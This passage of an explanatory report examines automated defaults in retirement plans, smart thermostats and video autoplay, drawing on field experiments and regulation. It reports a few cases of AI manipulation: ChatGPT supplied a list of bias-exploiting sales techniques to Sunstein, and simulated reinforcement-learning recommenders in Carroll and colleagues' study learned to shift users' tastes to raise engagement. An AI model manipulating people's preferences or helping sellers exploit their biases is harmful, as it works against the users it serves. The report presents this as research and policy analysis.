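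A badly chosen default contribution rate does the most damage to the employees who are least likely to change it. Laibson and Beshears (2025) studied a plan with a default of 12% of income. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so contributing exactly 12% was probably a poor choice for most employees. Only a quarter were still at the default after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults, but those who remained earned about a third less than their contribution rate would normally suggest. Similarly, Madrian and Shea found that 74% of employees earning under $20,000 kept the full default, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. An employer that relies on opt-outs to catch its mistakes will miss many of the mistakes that hurt poorer employees.

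Personal defaults could help if the predictions behind them are good. The Decision Lab's *How using age-based defaults can nudge 99% of employees* describes research at a firm moving from a traditional pension to individual accounts. A default based on age put 99% of employees in the plan the researchers judged best for them, and the policy worked for people with a wide range of attitudes to risk. The 99% figure depends on how the researchers defined the best plan, and it doesn't show that people retired better off. The Decision Lab also says the methods are unclear and the sample may be unrepresentative.

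Age is a promising basis for choosing between plans, because someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss. It is probably less useful for setting a contribution rate. Two 35-year-old employees on the same salary may differ in their debts, their partner's pension and the relatives they support, and an employer usually knows little about them. An engine could collect this information through questions, but each question brings back some of the effort of deciding that automatic enrolment avoids.

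### What people may lose by not choosing

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein defends choice engines by drawing on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued for freedom of choice partly on the ground that individuals know their own circumstances best. That argument weakens if an AI system has better information about some of those circumstances. Sunstein proposes using that information while keeping every option available.

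Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that Mill also thought judgement, like a muscle, is "improved only by being used". Someone who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car but no practice in weighing one thing against another. Over many years and many decisions, people would keep the right to opt out but become less able to use it well. As their judgement got worse, deferring to the engine would become more sensible, so they would practise even less. An engine designed to exploit them could then do so easily.

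The essay's other main objection is to the standard the engine applies. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, so someone has to decide which preferences count as biases. An engine with only payroll data might classify an employee as present-biased for saving just 2% of pay, when the employee is also helping a sibling with rent. If the engine keeps steering the employee towards saving, the employee may come to prioritise saving too and see the change as self-improvement. The Cosmos Institute therefore distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, which involves deciding for oneself what to want.

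The evidence for lost judgement is indirect. The essay cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on later exams without it. Students practise the same skill for weeks before a test, whereas people choose a retirement plan only a few times and learn decades later whether they chose well, so removing that choice would deprive them of less practice.

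A rough comparison of Madrian and Shea's figures shows that automatic enrolment barely changed the share of new employees who made a decision. Under the old system, 37% acted, by joining. Under automatic enrolment, 14% opted out and another 25% stayed in but changed the rate or the fund, for a total of 39%. These were not all the same sort of people, since some who would once have picked their own rate now kept the default, while others now had to act to stay out. The essay's objection is more persuasive for an engine that also handles cars, insurance and medical treatment, which is the kind of system the essay discusses.

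People may also like an option less when they haven't chosen it themselves. In the standard experiment, participants rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again, and the chosen item's rating usually rises. Critics pointed out that this rise doesn't prove that choosing changes preferences, as had been assumed for decades, because the choice might only reveal a preference that the first rating missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for this problem, with 2,191 participants in all, and still found a modest effect of 0.40 standard deviations, clearly above zero.

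The change in preferences that follows a choice may also last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, participants chose between hypothetical holiday destinations, and the shift in their ratings was still present two and a half to three years later. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that this happened only when people had chosen for themselves, not when a computer had told them what to pick. An employee whose employer picks the plan is much like the people who followed the computer.

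Choosing may affect later preferences differently for money than for holidays. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, which in effect decided at random whether they would take the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, and picked the target about equally often whether they had taken or rejected it before. This result doesn't rule out an effect on savers, because the first choice involved no real trade-offs, whereas choosing a retirement plan does.

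In Choi and colleagues' data, employees under automatic policies who left their jobs cashed out their accounts at about the same rate as other leavers with similar balances. This is a more direct clue that people don't value an account less because they never chose it, since they might otherwise cash it out more readily. The similarity is more striking because automatic enrolment also brings in people who are less keen to save.

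Sunstein answers worries about lost choice with the argument from *Choosing Not to Choose* that forcing people to choose is also paternalistic when they would rather delegate. This is a good argument against compulsory choice but a weaker defence of automatic enrolment, because the employee has not chosen to delegate and the employer has assumed that they would.

An employer can also keep the default and make choosing easier. Bhargava (2018) tested redesigned enrolment screens that differed only in psychological design, with the plan's financial terms unchanged. The better design raised the share of employees who personalised their enrolment from 60% to 69%, and average contributions from 5.41% to 6.03% of pay. The increase in contributions is about as large as the long-run effect Choi and colleagues estimated for automatic enrolment, but Bhargava measured initial contributions, before people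 change jobs and cash out. Clearer screens would also address part of the Cosmos Institute's complaint, since more employees would make the decision themselves.

### Who answers for the default

*The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) considers what happens when software takes over arranging people's options. In their account, somebody sets an objective, and the choice architect's job is to select which option to encourage and how, based on what seems most likely to achieve that objective. Software can do this for millions of people at once, faster and less transparently than a human team. Mills and Sætra argue that humans can still be fully responsible for what these systems do, because people design, deploy and control them. Some scholars disagree because the systems are so complex.

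Mills and Sætra's argument focuses on whoever sets the engine's objective. An engine built to maximise employees' retirement income and one built to maximise a provider's fees could run on nearly the same software. Mills and Sætra also distinguish a nudge's effectiveness, meaning the share of people who end up with the option the architect wants, from whether it leaves them better off. The 3% money market default was very effective in that first sense. In practice, it may still be hard to say which human is responsible, since one company may build the engine, another may sell the plans and the employer may only have signed the contract.

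Sunstein expects some engines to be bad. They may rely on a few crude facts such as age and income, or have biases of their own. Their operators may want to take people's money, for instance by enrolling them in plans with high fees. To see how easily AI could help with manipulation, Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a guide to exploiting people's biases to sell them an expensive car. It listed ten techniques, including false urgency and a decoy model, and added remarks about ethics that a seller could easily ignore.

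The safeguards Sunstein asks for mostly extend existing consumer protection. Regulators would check engines for deception and manipulation, and the law might restrict hidden fees and dominated options. A dominated option is a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none, such as a fund that charges more than an otherwise identical one. Sunstein leaves open whether the designers of choice engines are fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put their clients' interests first.

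A ban on dominated options would rule out the overpriced fund but not the default that Madrian and Shea studied, which was a money market fund. Such a fund is safer than shares, so it isn't worse in every respect, even though it's a poor place for a 25-year-old to keep all their retirement savings for 40 years. A fiduciary duty would do more to prevent such a default, because it would oblige the designer to consider whether the default suits the people likely to stay in it.

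## Thermostats and home energy devices that act on their own

A smart thermostat records within minutes how a new setting has changed a room's temperature and whether somebody has changed the setting back, whereas an employer may wait decades to find out whether a retirement default suited its staff. This quick feedback has let researchers run large field experiments on home energy devices that act on their own, and measure how much people save and how much discomfort they accept.

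### From a forecast to a warmer room

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, which becomes harder as more of the supply comes from wind and sun. Many utilities run demand response programmes, which get customers to use less power when it is scarce or shift their use to another time.

An ordinary programmable thermostat follows the schedule a household enters. Smart thermostats can also adjust the temperature based on their own estimates. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) describes models that use the location of people's phones to tell when a home is empty, and others that respond to the local weather. Some also learn how quickly a particular house warms and cools.

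Devices often don't need to predict electricity prices, because a time-of-use tariff fixes them in advance for each part of the day. The main uncertainty is whether the people inside will mind the temperature changes. Eco+, software for Ecobee thermostats, cools the house before the price rises and then lets it warm to between 1 and 4°F above the scheduled setting. The household chooses how strongly the software reacts on a scale from 1 to 5, with a default of 4, and can still change the temperature at any time.

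A utility can also control devices directly. When it expects high demand, it sends a signal that lowers the heating, switches off the water heater or delays a car's charging. The utility assumes that the household can wait a few hours for a full tank of hot water or a charged car, so a driver who needs the car that evening has to override the delay.

### Automatic control compared with a phone app

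Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, tested this kind of control with a large Canadian utility from February 2022 to June 2023. They randomly assigned 1,661 eligible households to one of three programmes or two comparison groups. Households in the programmes had about three "peak events" a month, each lasting three hours, and could earn C$1 to C$6 per event for using less electricity. The timing was random and different for each household, so the researchers could compare homes with an event to homes without one at the same hour.

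| Programme | What happened during an event | Invited households that joined | Average cut in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility turned devices down unless the household opted out | 42% | 26.3% |
| Tech | The household had the same equipment but had to turn devices down itself, for example in an app | 48% | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household had no control equipment and had to act by hand | 59% | 5.3% |

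The app let people switch off a water heater or car charger with two taps, yet its users saved no more than people who had to walk over to the appliance. Attention seems to explain most of the difference between the programmes. On event days when nobody opened the app, Central households still cut their use by 22%, while the other two groups cut theirs by 2%. Larger rewards had no detectable effect. A household that cut its use by the Central average would have earned C$1, too little for most people to rearrange an evening, because the next reward required a 30% cut.

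Fewer households joined the Central programme, which used automatic control, than the Manual programme, partly because some installations were not completed. But even if households that didn't join kept their energy use the same, Central would have cut use by about 11% per invited household, compared with 3% for Manual and 2% for Tech.

These households were unusually willing to take part. They came from the roughly 9,000 people who downloaded the utility's app after it emailed about 306,000 customers and advertised elsewhere. Because the events were random, the trial tested whether people accept automatic control, but not whether a utility can predict when it will be needed.

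Electricity use also jumped right after each event, as water heaters and chargers came back on. A utility that ended an event in every home at once could create a new peak, so Bailey and colleagues suggest staggering the end times.

### Measuring discomfort

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) included a measure of comfort, which Bailey and colleagues lacked. The study covered 2,133 Ecobee thermostats in Ontario in the summer of 2019. Ecobee encouraged 1,319 randomly chosen owners to enrol in Eco+, and the other 814 were the control group. Only 367 of the encouraged households used the feature that responds to electricity prices.

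Most of the encouraged group never used the feature, so comparing everyone encouraged with everyone else would understate its effect. Encouragement cut air conditioning by an average of 1.73 minutes per peak hour and raised use of the feature by about 24 percentage points. Blonz and colleagues divided the cut by the increase in use to estimate the effect on households that used the feature because of the encouragement. Those households cut air conditioning by roughly seven minutes per peak hour, or 88% of the control group's 8.25 minutes.

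This method assumes that the encouragement worked only through the price feature. Another 701 households turned on Eco+ without that feature, and Eco+ has four other components, so the price feature's true effect may be somewhat smaller. Still, most of the savings came in the expensive hours, which suggests that the price feature caused them.

To measure discomfort, Blonz and colleagues compared the actual temperature with the one each household had preferred in July, before the experiment:

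discomfort in one hour = M × (1/12) × Σ |T − T\*|

T is the indoor temperature in each of the hour's twelve five-minute intervals, and T\* is the preferred temperature. M is 1 if a sensor detected movement during the hour and 0 if it didn't, so a hot but empty house has a discomfort score of 0. Someone who prefers 72°F and spends an hour at 74°F has a score of 2.

The feature raised the thermostat setting by 1.7°F in peak hours, but average discomfort rose by only about 0.2°F, partly because houses warm slowly and many were empty. Discomfort increased significantly only in the third of households where people were usually home, by 0.5 to 0.6°F on average between 7 am and 7 pm. All groups saved about the same amount, 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

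Those savings are too small to justify asking the household every day. If answering took 50 cents' worth of effort, as in the earlier cost calculation, the effort would outweigh the savings. Combined across many households, however, the savings are useful to the grid. Blonz and colleagues estimate that if Ontario gave away 100,000 smart thermostats and 24% of recipients used the feature, demand between 4 and 5 pm would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak hours.

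### Smart thermostats that saved nothing

Brandon and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict these results. In 2012 and 2013 they recruited 1,385 Californian households and offered a random half of them a free smart thermostat. Of the households offered one, 73% had it installed. Engineering models predicted that the thermostats would save 1.3% of electricity and 4% of natural gas. In the most detailed analysis, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.7%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

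The gas result rules out the predicted saving. The electricity result is less conclusive because its margin of error runs from a cut of about 4% to a rise of about 4%, which includes a saving of 1.3%.

Brandon and colleagues also looked at how people used the thermostats, mostly with data from the Northern California homes. Nearly everyone set a schedule, and the average settings were frugal: 78.8°F for cooling, slightly above the 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends, and 64°F for heating, below the recommended 68°F. But people also overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to get more heating in winter or more cooling in summer. The phone app had made it easier to save energy, but also easier to turn up the heating.

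Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, which is close to what engineers had promised. Electricity use showed no similar difference. People who program a thermostat carefully may be careful with energy anyway, so the schedules may not have caused the gas saving.

Who made the decisions helps explain why the results differ. In California, households chose the settings and the thermostat mostly carried them out. More than 90% of these households also paid prices that didn't depend on the time of day, so they had little reason to avoid peak hours. They resemble Bailey and colleagues' Tech group, who had good equipment but still had to do the saving themselves. In Ontario and in the Central programme, the software made the change and people had to act to stop it.

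### Are overrides mistakes?

Override rates for automatic settings are hard to compare because each study counts something different. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a figure of up to 30% for utility-controlled programmes, while the figure for the Central programme is 4%.

| Setting | Overrides | What the figure counts |
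|---|---|---|
| Utility-controlled programmes | Up to 30% | Households that override during events |
| Central programme, Canada | 4% | Devices taken out of an event |
| Ontario thermostats | About 5% | Summer days with a manual change in peak hours |
| California thermostats | 1.7 a day | All temporary changes to the schedule |

The Ontario figure covers homes with and without the price feature, and it leaves out days when someone had fixed the temperature by hand before the peak began. Before the experiment, such manual "holds" were in force about a third of the time. Although the daily override rate was low, 77% of the Ontario households overrode their thermostat at least once during the study.

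Brandon and colleagues compare the overrides to patients not taking prescribed medicine. The comparison works if the household really wants the schedule and the override is a lapse, as some overrides may well be. Someone who comes home to a hot house may set the temperature far lower than they want, hoping to cool it faster, and the bill arrives weeks later. Saed Alizamir, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on smart thermostat data, tells the Darden School of Business that customers have "cognitive limitations" that only detailed data reveal.

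Many thermostat overrides seem to reflect what people want. In Ontario, discomfort rose sharply in the minutes before an override, and movement in the home also increased, which suggests that some people had just come back to a warm house. *Motivations and Actions* lists reasons besides comfort, including control over household expenses, the timing of activities at home and a general wish for autonomy.

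A few Californian households set their heating to about 55°F every morning and turned it up by hand at different times in the afternoon or evening. This makes sense if you know when you will leave home but not when you will return. A measure that counts overrides as failures would rank these households among the worst.

A thermostat could treat repeated overrides as evidence that its schedule is wrong. If someone lowers the temperature at four every Tuesday, the thermostat should probably start doing so itself. The absence of an override is weaker evidence that the schedule is right, because the house may have been empty. Researchers could find out how many overrides are mistakes by showing people the cost of each change before they make it and seeing how many go ahead.

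### Heatwaves and emergencies

Automation suits ordinary summer days because the same small decision comes up often. The average Eco+ household in Ontario had 93 days in the summer of 2019 when the price feature might have run. A bad adjustment makes a room a few degrees too warm, a person can reverse it in seconds, and sensors record the result. There are few other automatic decisions where mistakes do so little harm and feedback is so good.

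In a heatwave, a few extra degrees can be dangerous. Blonz and colleagues' measure gives the same score to a room at 75°F instead of 72°F as to one at 83°F instead of 80°F, though the second is much more dangerous for a frail person. Frail people are also likely to be at home during the day, like the people who bore the discomfort in Ontario. Someone who is asleep or confused by the heat may not override the thermostat. Results from Ontario's mild summers are therefore weak evidence of how far a utility can safely go in a hotter place. A sensible programme would set a maximum indoor temperature and leave out homes where heat is a medical risk.

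People in Ontario overrode their thermostats on 2.8% of days when the outdoor temperature stayed below about 70°F, and on more than 6% of days above 80°F. A utility should therefore expect somewhat more people to drop out on the days when it most needs them.

Failing to reduce demand during a power shortage can also be deadly. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (Brewer and Crozier, 2025) cites 172 deaths from the 2021 cold spell that overwhelmed the Texas electricity grid. A small automatic change in many homes may be much safer than a power cut, which households cannot override. In a severe shortage, a utility might want to block overrides of the automatic changes too, for an hour or two. But that would remove the safeguard that made those changes acceptable, when a wrong one could do the most harm.

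Asking people to turn down their own thermostats can also work in an emergency. On 30 January 2019, during extreme cold, a fire at a gas facility left Michigan short of heating fuel. The utility asked people by email, on social media and in the news to turn down their heating, but almost nobody with a smart thermostat did. At 10:30 pm the state sent an alert to mobile phones asking people to set their heating to 65°F or lower, and they began to respond within five minutes. Brewer and Crozier compared Michigan with four neighbouring states and found that households lowered their settings by 1.1°F on average. The gas system kept running, partly because industrial customers also cut their use.

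The response to the request faded before the emergency ended, and households already below 65°F tended to do less, perhaps because they took the target to mean they had done enough. An alert like this probably works partly because it is rare. If a utility sent one three times a month, households would soon treat it like any other phone notification.

### Consent, notice and opting out

The Central programme gave households several chances to refuse. They had to accept an emailed invitation that described the equipment, the events and the likely rewards, and then let an electrician install the controls. They were notified 21 hours before each event and again 2 hours before. They could press one button to remove all their devices from a coming event, or remove a single device during an event, for instance by turning the thermostat up. The only penalty for opting out was a smaller reward.

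These rules address many of the problems with automatic shopping, because people knew what the utility would change and when, and could refuse in advance. The rules may be one reason only 4% opted out, so a utility that dropped the notifications could not count on the same rate.

Eco+ relies more on one decision at the start, when owners agree to the terms, choose a level on the scale, and name their utility and tariff. About 80% of encouraged households enrolled, but only 62% of those named their utility. Only 61% of that group said they paid time-of-use prices, although more than 90% of Ontario households do. Many people apparently didn't know their tariff. A utility could supply that detail automatically, which would let more people use the feature while still deciding for themselves whether to enrol.

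By the following January, 72% of enrolled households had kept the level they first chose. Of the 318 that had changed it, 55% had moved towards comfort and 45% towards greater savings. Inertia could explain why most households kept their level, but not why so many of those that changed it gave the software more control.

Asking for consent keeps programmes small. UsersTCP (2026) reports on a trial in which the Ontario utility Hydro One sent postcards to more than 135,000 customers, and emails to some of them, about letting it adjust their heating and cooling. Only a small fraction had the right equipment and enrolled. Automatic enrolment would presumably raise that number, as it did for retirement plans, but it would enrol people who had never agreed to let a utility change their home's temperature. Ontario households have paid time-of-use prices by default since 2012, with the right to opt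 out, but Eco+ users decide for themselves whether their thermostat should respond to those prices.

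## Video feeds that choose and play the next clip

A video feed gets feedback even faster than a smart thermostat. Within seconds of starting a clip, the platform can detect whether the viewer has kept watching, skipped it or closed the app, and use that response to choose the next clip. But it has no target to compare the response with. Researchers in Ontario could compare a room's temperature with the one the household preferred, while a video platform can measure that someone watched for 90 minutes but not whether they wanted to watch for that long or for only 20.

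### From a catalogue to the next clip

A large platform has too many videos to assess them all each time a clip ends, so it first gathers a much smaller set of candidates. These might include new videos from accounts the viewer follows and videos that people with similar histories have watched. A model then predicts the viewer's response to each one, such as how long they would watch and how likely they are to like it, share it or tap "not interested". A decision rule combines these predictions into a score for each candidate, and the app plays the clip with the highest score.

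A simple rule might be

score = predicted seconds of watching + 30 × P(like) − w × P("not interested")

where P is a predicted probability and w is how heavily the platform counts a tap on "not interested". The numbers below are invented.

| Clip | Predicted watching | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score if w = 100 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 20 seconds | 0.10 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
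| Prank | 26 seconds | 0.02 | 0.08 | 18.6 | 25.0 |

With the same predictions, the cooking clip plays if w is 100 and the prank plays if w is 20. Arguments about "the algorithm" are often about weights like w, which someone at the company chose.

After the clip plays, the platform records the response, updates its estimates and chooses the next clip. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models a version of this loop in which each new list of items depends on all the earlier lists and on what the user picked from them. When a person picks one of ten thumbnails, the platform also learns something about the nine videos they passed over. A feed that plays one clip at a time gives them nothing to pick from, so the platform has to rely mostly on how long they keep watching.

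Many services have two kinds of recommendation list. *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a tool for running experiments on video recommendation, distinguishes the home feed, where a user starts, from the watch page, which determines how the session continues. Autoplay works on the watch page.

### What the viewer no longer decides

On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach. With autoplay on, which is the default, the episode starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. With autoplay off, it starts only if someone presses the button. As with the smart shelf, the setting removes or restores the human decision without changing the recommendation.

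When someone has just finished episode three, it is easy to predict that they would choose episode four over anything else, but much harder to predict whether they want to watch anything more tonight. Autoplay starts the next episode as if they do. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* quotes the complaint that five seconds is "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider why they opened the app.

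Infinite scroll still requires a swipe, but it removes the end of the page, where the viewer might have decided to stop. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) notes that a swipe on TikTok could count as a form of active consent. That consent is weak, because the swipe that rejects the current clip also accepts one the viewer hasn't seen.

Viewers can still override the feed by stopping, skipping or tapping "not interested". They can skip a clip only once it has started, and tapping "not interested" asks the platform for different subjects, which doesn't help someone who is staying up too late watching. Switching autoplay off would help more directly, but Netflix offers that setting only in a web browser, and 92% of the people in the Netflix study watched on a smart TV.

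### Why longer viewing can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that wanted only to please its users could still misjudge what they want. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

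One model divides a viewer into an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a clip tempts the impulsive side, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time the impulsive side is likely to waste.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side wants to watch, and each clip is worth v on average. The same time spent on something else would be worth W, so the net benefit is v − W per clip. After each clip there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. In the second phase it has had enough and gets nothing from the clips, but the viewer keeps going for as long as each clip tempts the impulsive side, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The averages are

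session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the viewer stays away and both figures are zero.

For example, if v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the viewer wants ten clips on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Change to the feed | Average clips watched | Net benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| None (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
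| Clips become moreish (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Clips become very moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Clips become slightly more moreish still (p = 0.833) | 15 | 0 |
| Clips become too moreish (p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Clips hold the viewer's real interest for longer (q = 0.929, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 clips, but one is worth seven times as much to the viewer as the other. A platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its clips more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, the viewer will eventually gain nothing from watching. Making the clips any more moreish then causes the viewer to quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey", and engagement collapses after rising steadily.

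Moreishness can benefit the viewer, because clips that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p as clips become more moreish. The viewer then does best when p is 0.5, with a net benefit of 6 from 11 clips, which is more than the original feed gives. But a platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.9, where the viewer watches between 18 and 19 clips and has no net benefit.

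Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effect of features such as autoplay depends on the content, just as automatic refills do more harm with chips than with salad. Autoplay presumably makes people more likely to keep watching, since continuing no longer takes any effort. That would matter much more for an endless supply of clips that people regret watching than for a weekly documentary.

The model treats the reflective side's wishes as what the person really wants, which is debatable. Someone who planned to watch one episode and watched three may have had a better evening than planned. The model also assumes that people can estimate how much a visit will benefit them. That assumption is generous, since people who open an app for five minutes often stay longer. The evidence for the model is indirect. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stop using social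 media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

### Feeds that change what people want

People's tastes change in response to what they watch, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. A system that learns from viewing is therefore learning partly from its own earlier choices. If it predicts that someone likes football, plays them a lot of football clips, and they develop an interest as a result, the prediction becomes correct because the system acted on it.

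Carroll and colleagues are most concerned about systems that maximise engagement over a long period. Many of these use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions produce the most total reward. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more videos cater to them or because people who have them respond more predictably. A long-term system can therefore increase engagement by shifting people towards those tastes. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to manipulate people, because any change in taste that raises future viewing also raises its reward.

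Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and users whose tastes moved close to either of two other directions chose more predictably. Users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers then compared a short-term feed, which maximised immediate engagement, with a long-term feed trained by reinforcement learning.

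To judge the results, the researchers scored the items people chose against three sets of tastes: those people had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions of both feeds with all three scores as the reward, which in effect penalised the feeds for shifting people's tastes.

| Feed | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
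|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term feed produced the most engagement, but only because it had changed people's tastes. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-term feed also changed people's tastes, though less, so a platform can't entirely avoid the problem by optimizing only for short-term engagement. The penalty largely fixed the problem for the long-term feed but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might not.

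A platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from the lists users had been shown and what they picked. They then used the model to simulate how people would respond to a new feed before anyone saw it. The penalty still worked when they trained the feed on this model. The model overestimated how well the feed without a penalty would do, but it ranked the two feeds correctly.

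All of this happened in a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. They acknowledge that some real settings may not reward it, and that real people's tastes change in more complicated ways. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice.

Carroll and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the content a system displayed affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. Those studies suggest that a feed can influence its users, but they don't show that a deployed feed has learned to steer tastes because it is rewarded for doing so. In the holiday experiment described earlier, people's tastes shifted only when they had chosen for themselves. Autoplay may therefore change tastes less than a menu does, although choosing a holiday is very different from watching hundreds of clips.

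It is also hard to decide which changes in preference are harmful, since a feed that introduces someone to jazz changes their preferences too. Researchers can avoid judging each change by comparing people with how they would have developed under random recommendations. But a random feed also influences people, and few people would choose it as a guide to who they should become.

### What happened when Netflix viewers turned autoplay off

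University of Chicago researchers tested the effects of autoplay in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned 38 to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, which provided accurate data for the study and the six months before it.

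| Measure | Average before the study | Estimated effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between videos in a session | About 1 minute | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

The 21 minutes is a difference between the groups. Daily viewing rose in both during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. The change in session length is easier to interpret, because sessions became shorter in the group without autoplay and stayed about the same length in the control group.

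The null result for time between sessions fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues fairly well. If autoplay mainly helps a viewer's impulsive side keep watching, removing it should shorten sessions without affecting the more considered decision to start one.

The viewing records can't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, so some of the reduction in viewing time may come from episodes that would have played while they slept. That would still be an effect of autoplay, but it would give participants little extra free time in the evening.

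The sample was also small, and in a group of 38 a few heavy viewers could account for part of the gap. The researchers judged the size of the effects against how much each group's average had varied over the previous six months, which doesn't fully capture how differently individuals might respond to being in a study. They excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, which left out the people most likely to dislike it. The study was too short to show whether viewers would adapt.

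Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, but 62% disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically. With autoplay off, one participant who had to press the button each time noticed that they were on their third episode. After the study, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to keep it off and 13% were undecided. Some wanted it back so they wouldn't have to find the remote. One just liked "putting things back like they were", a form of inertia that favours the original default.

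The test from the start of the report, which weighs the burden of deciding against the harm from errors, gives a rough estimate here. A session of three episodes has two gaps, so asking the viewer takes about 48 seconds in total, while autoplay lengthens the average session by 17.6 minutes. If only time matters, asking is better when viewers would rather have skipped more than about 5% of the extra viewing. The calculation leaves out the effort of reaching for the remote, which some participants seemed to mind more than the delay.

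Participants answered without knowing how much autoplay had affected viewing. Netflix could show each viewer that figure and then ask which setting they want. The researchers also suggest switching autoplay off by default, or letting viewers set a longer countdown or a limit on how many episodes play before it stops. The episode limit looks especially promising because viewers could choose three episodes in advance without having to get up after the first two.

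### Better recommendations and viewing time

Autoplay seems to change viewing much more than better recommendations do. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Netflix gave some users more relevant recommendations. Their viewing hours rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62%, the number of days on which they watched anything by 0.21%, and the number of different titles they watched by 1.2%.

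The two experiments aren't directly comparable. The field experiment improved a system that was already good, and small studies like the autoplay one tend to overestimate effects when they find them. But the gap between their results is very wide. Zielnicki and colleagues, cited in the paper, estimate that even going back to the main type of recommendation algorithm from ten years ago would cut the number of days with a play by only 4%.

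The field experiment also gives some reason to think that better predictions help viewers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, opening the app is a reflective decision, so a rise in the number of days people watch is more encouraging than longer sessions would be. People also tried more titles, contrary to the common fear that recommendations narrow what they see. But the experiment measured what people watched, not whether they were glad they had. Netflix viewers pay for a subscription and mostly watch long series, so neither result is much evidence about a free app that plays short clips.

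### The European Commission's cases against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from their design, including their recommender systems, and to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. It opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The findings are allegations that TikTok can answer, and they don't establish that its design has harmed anyone.

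The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. It alleges that TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission argues that the features put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new content, which may lead to compulsive use. It also alleges that TikTok disregarded warning signs such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

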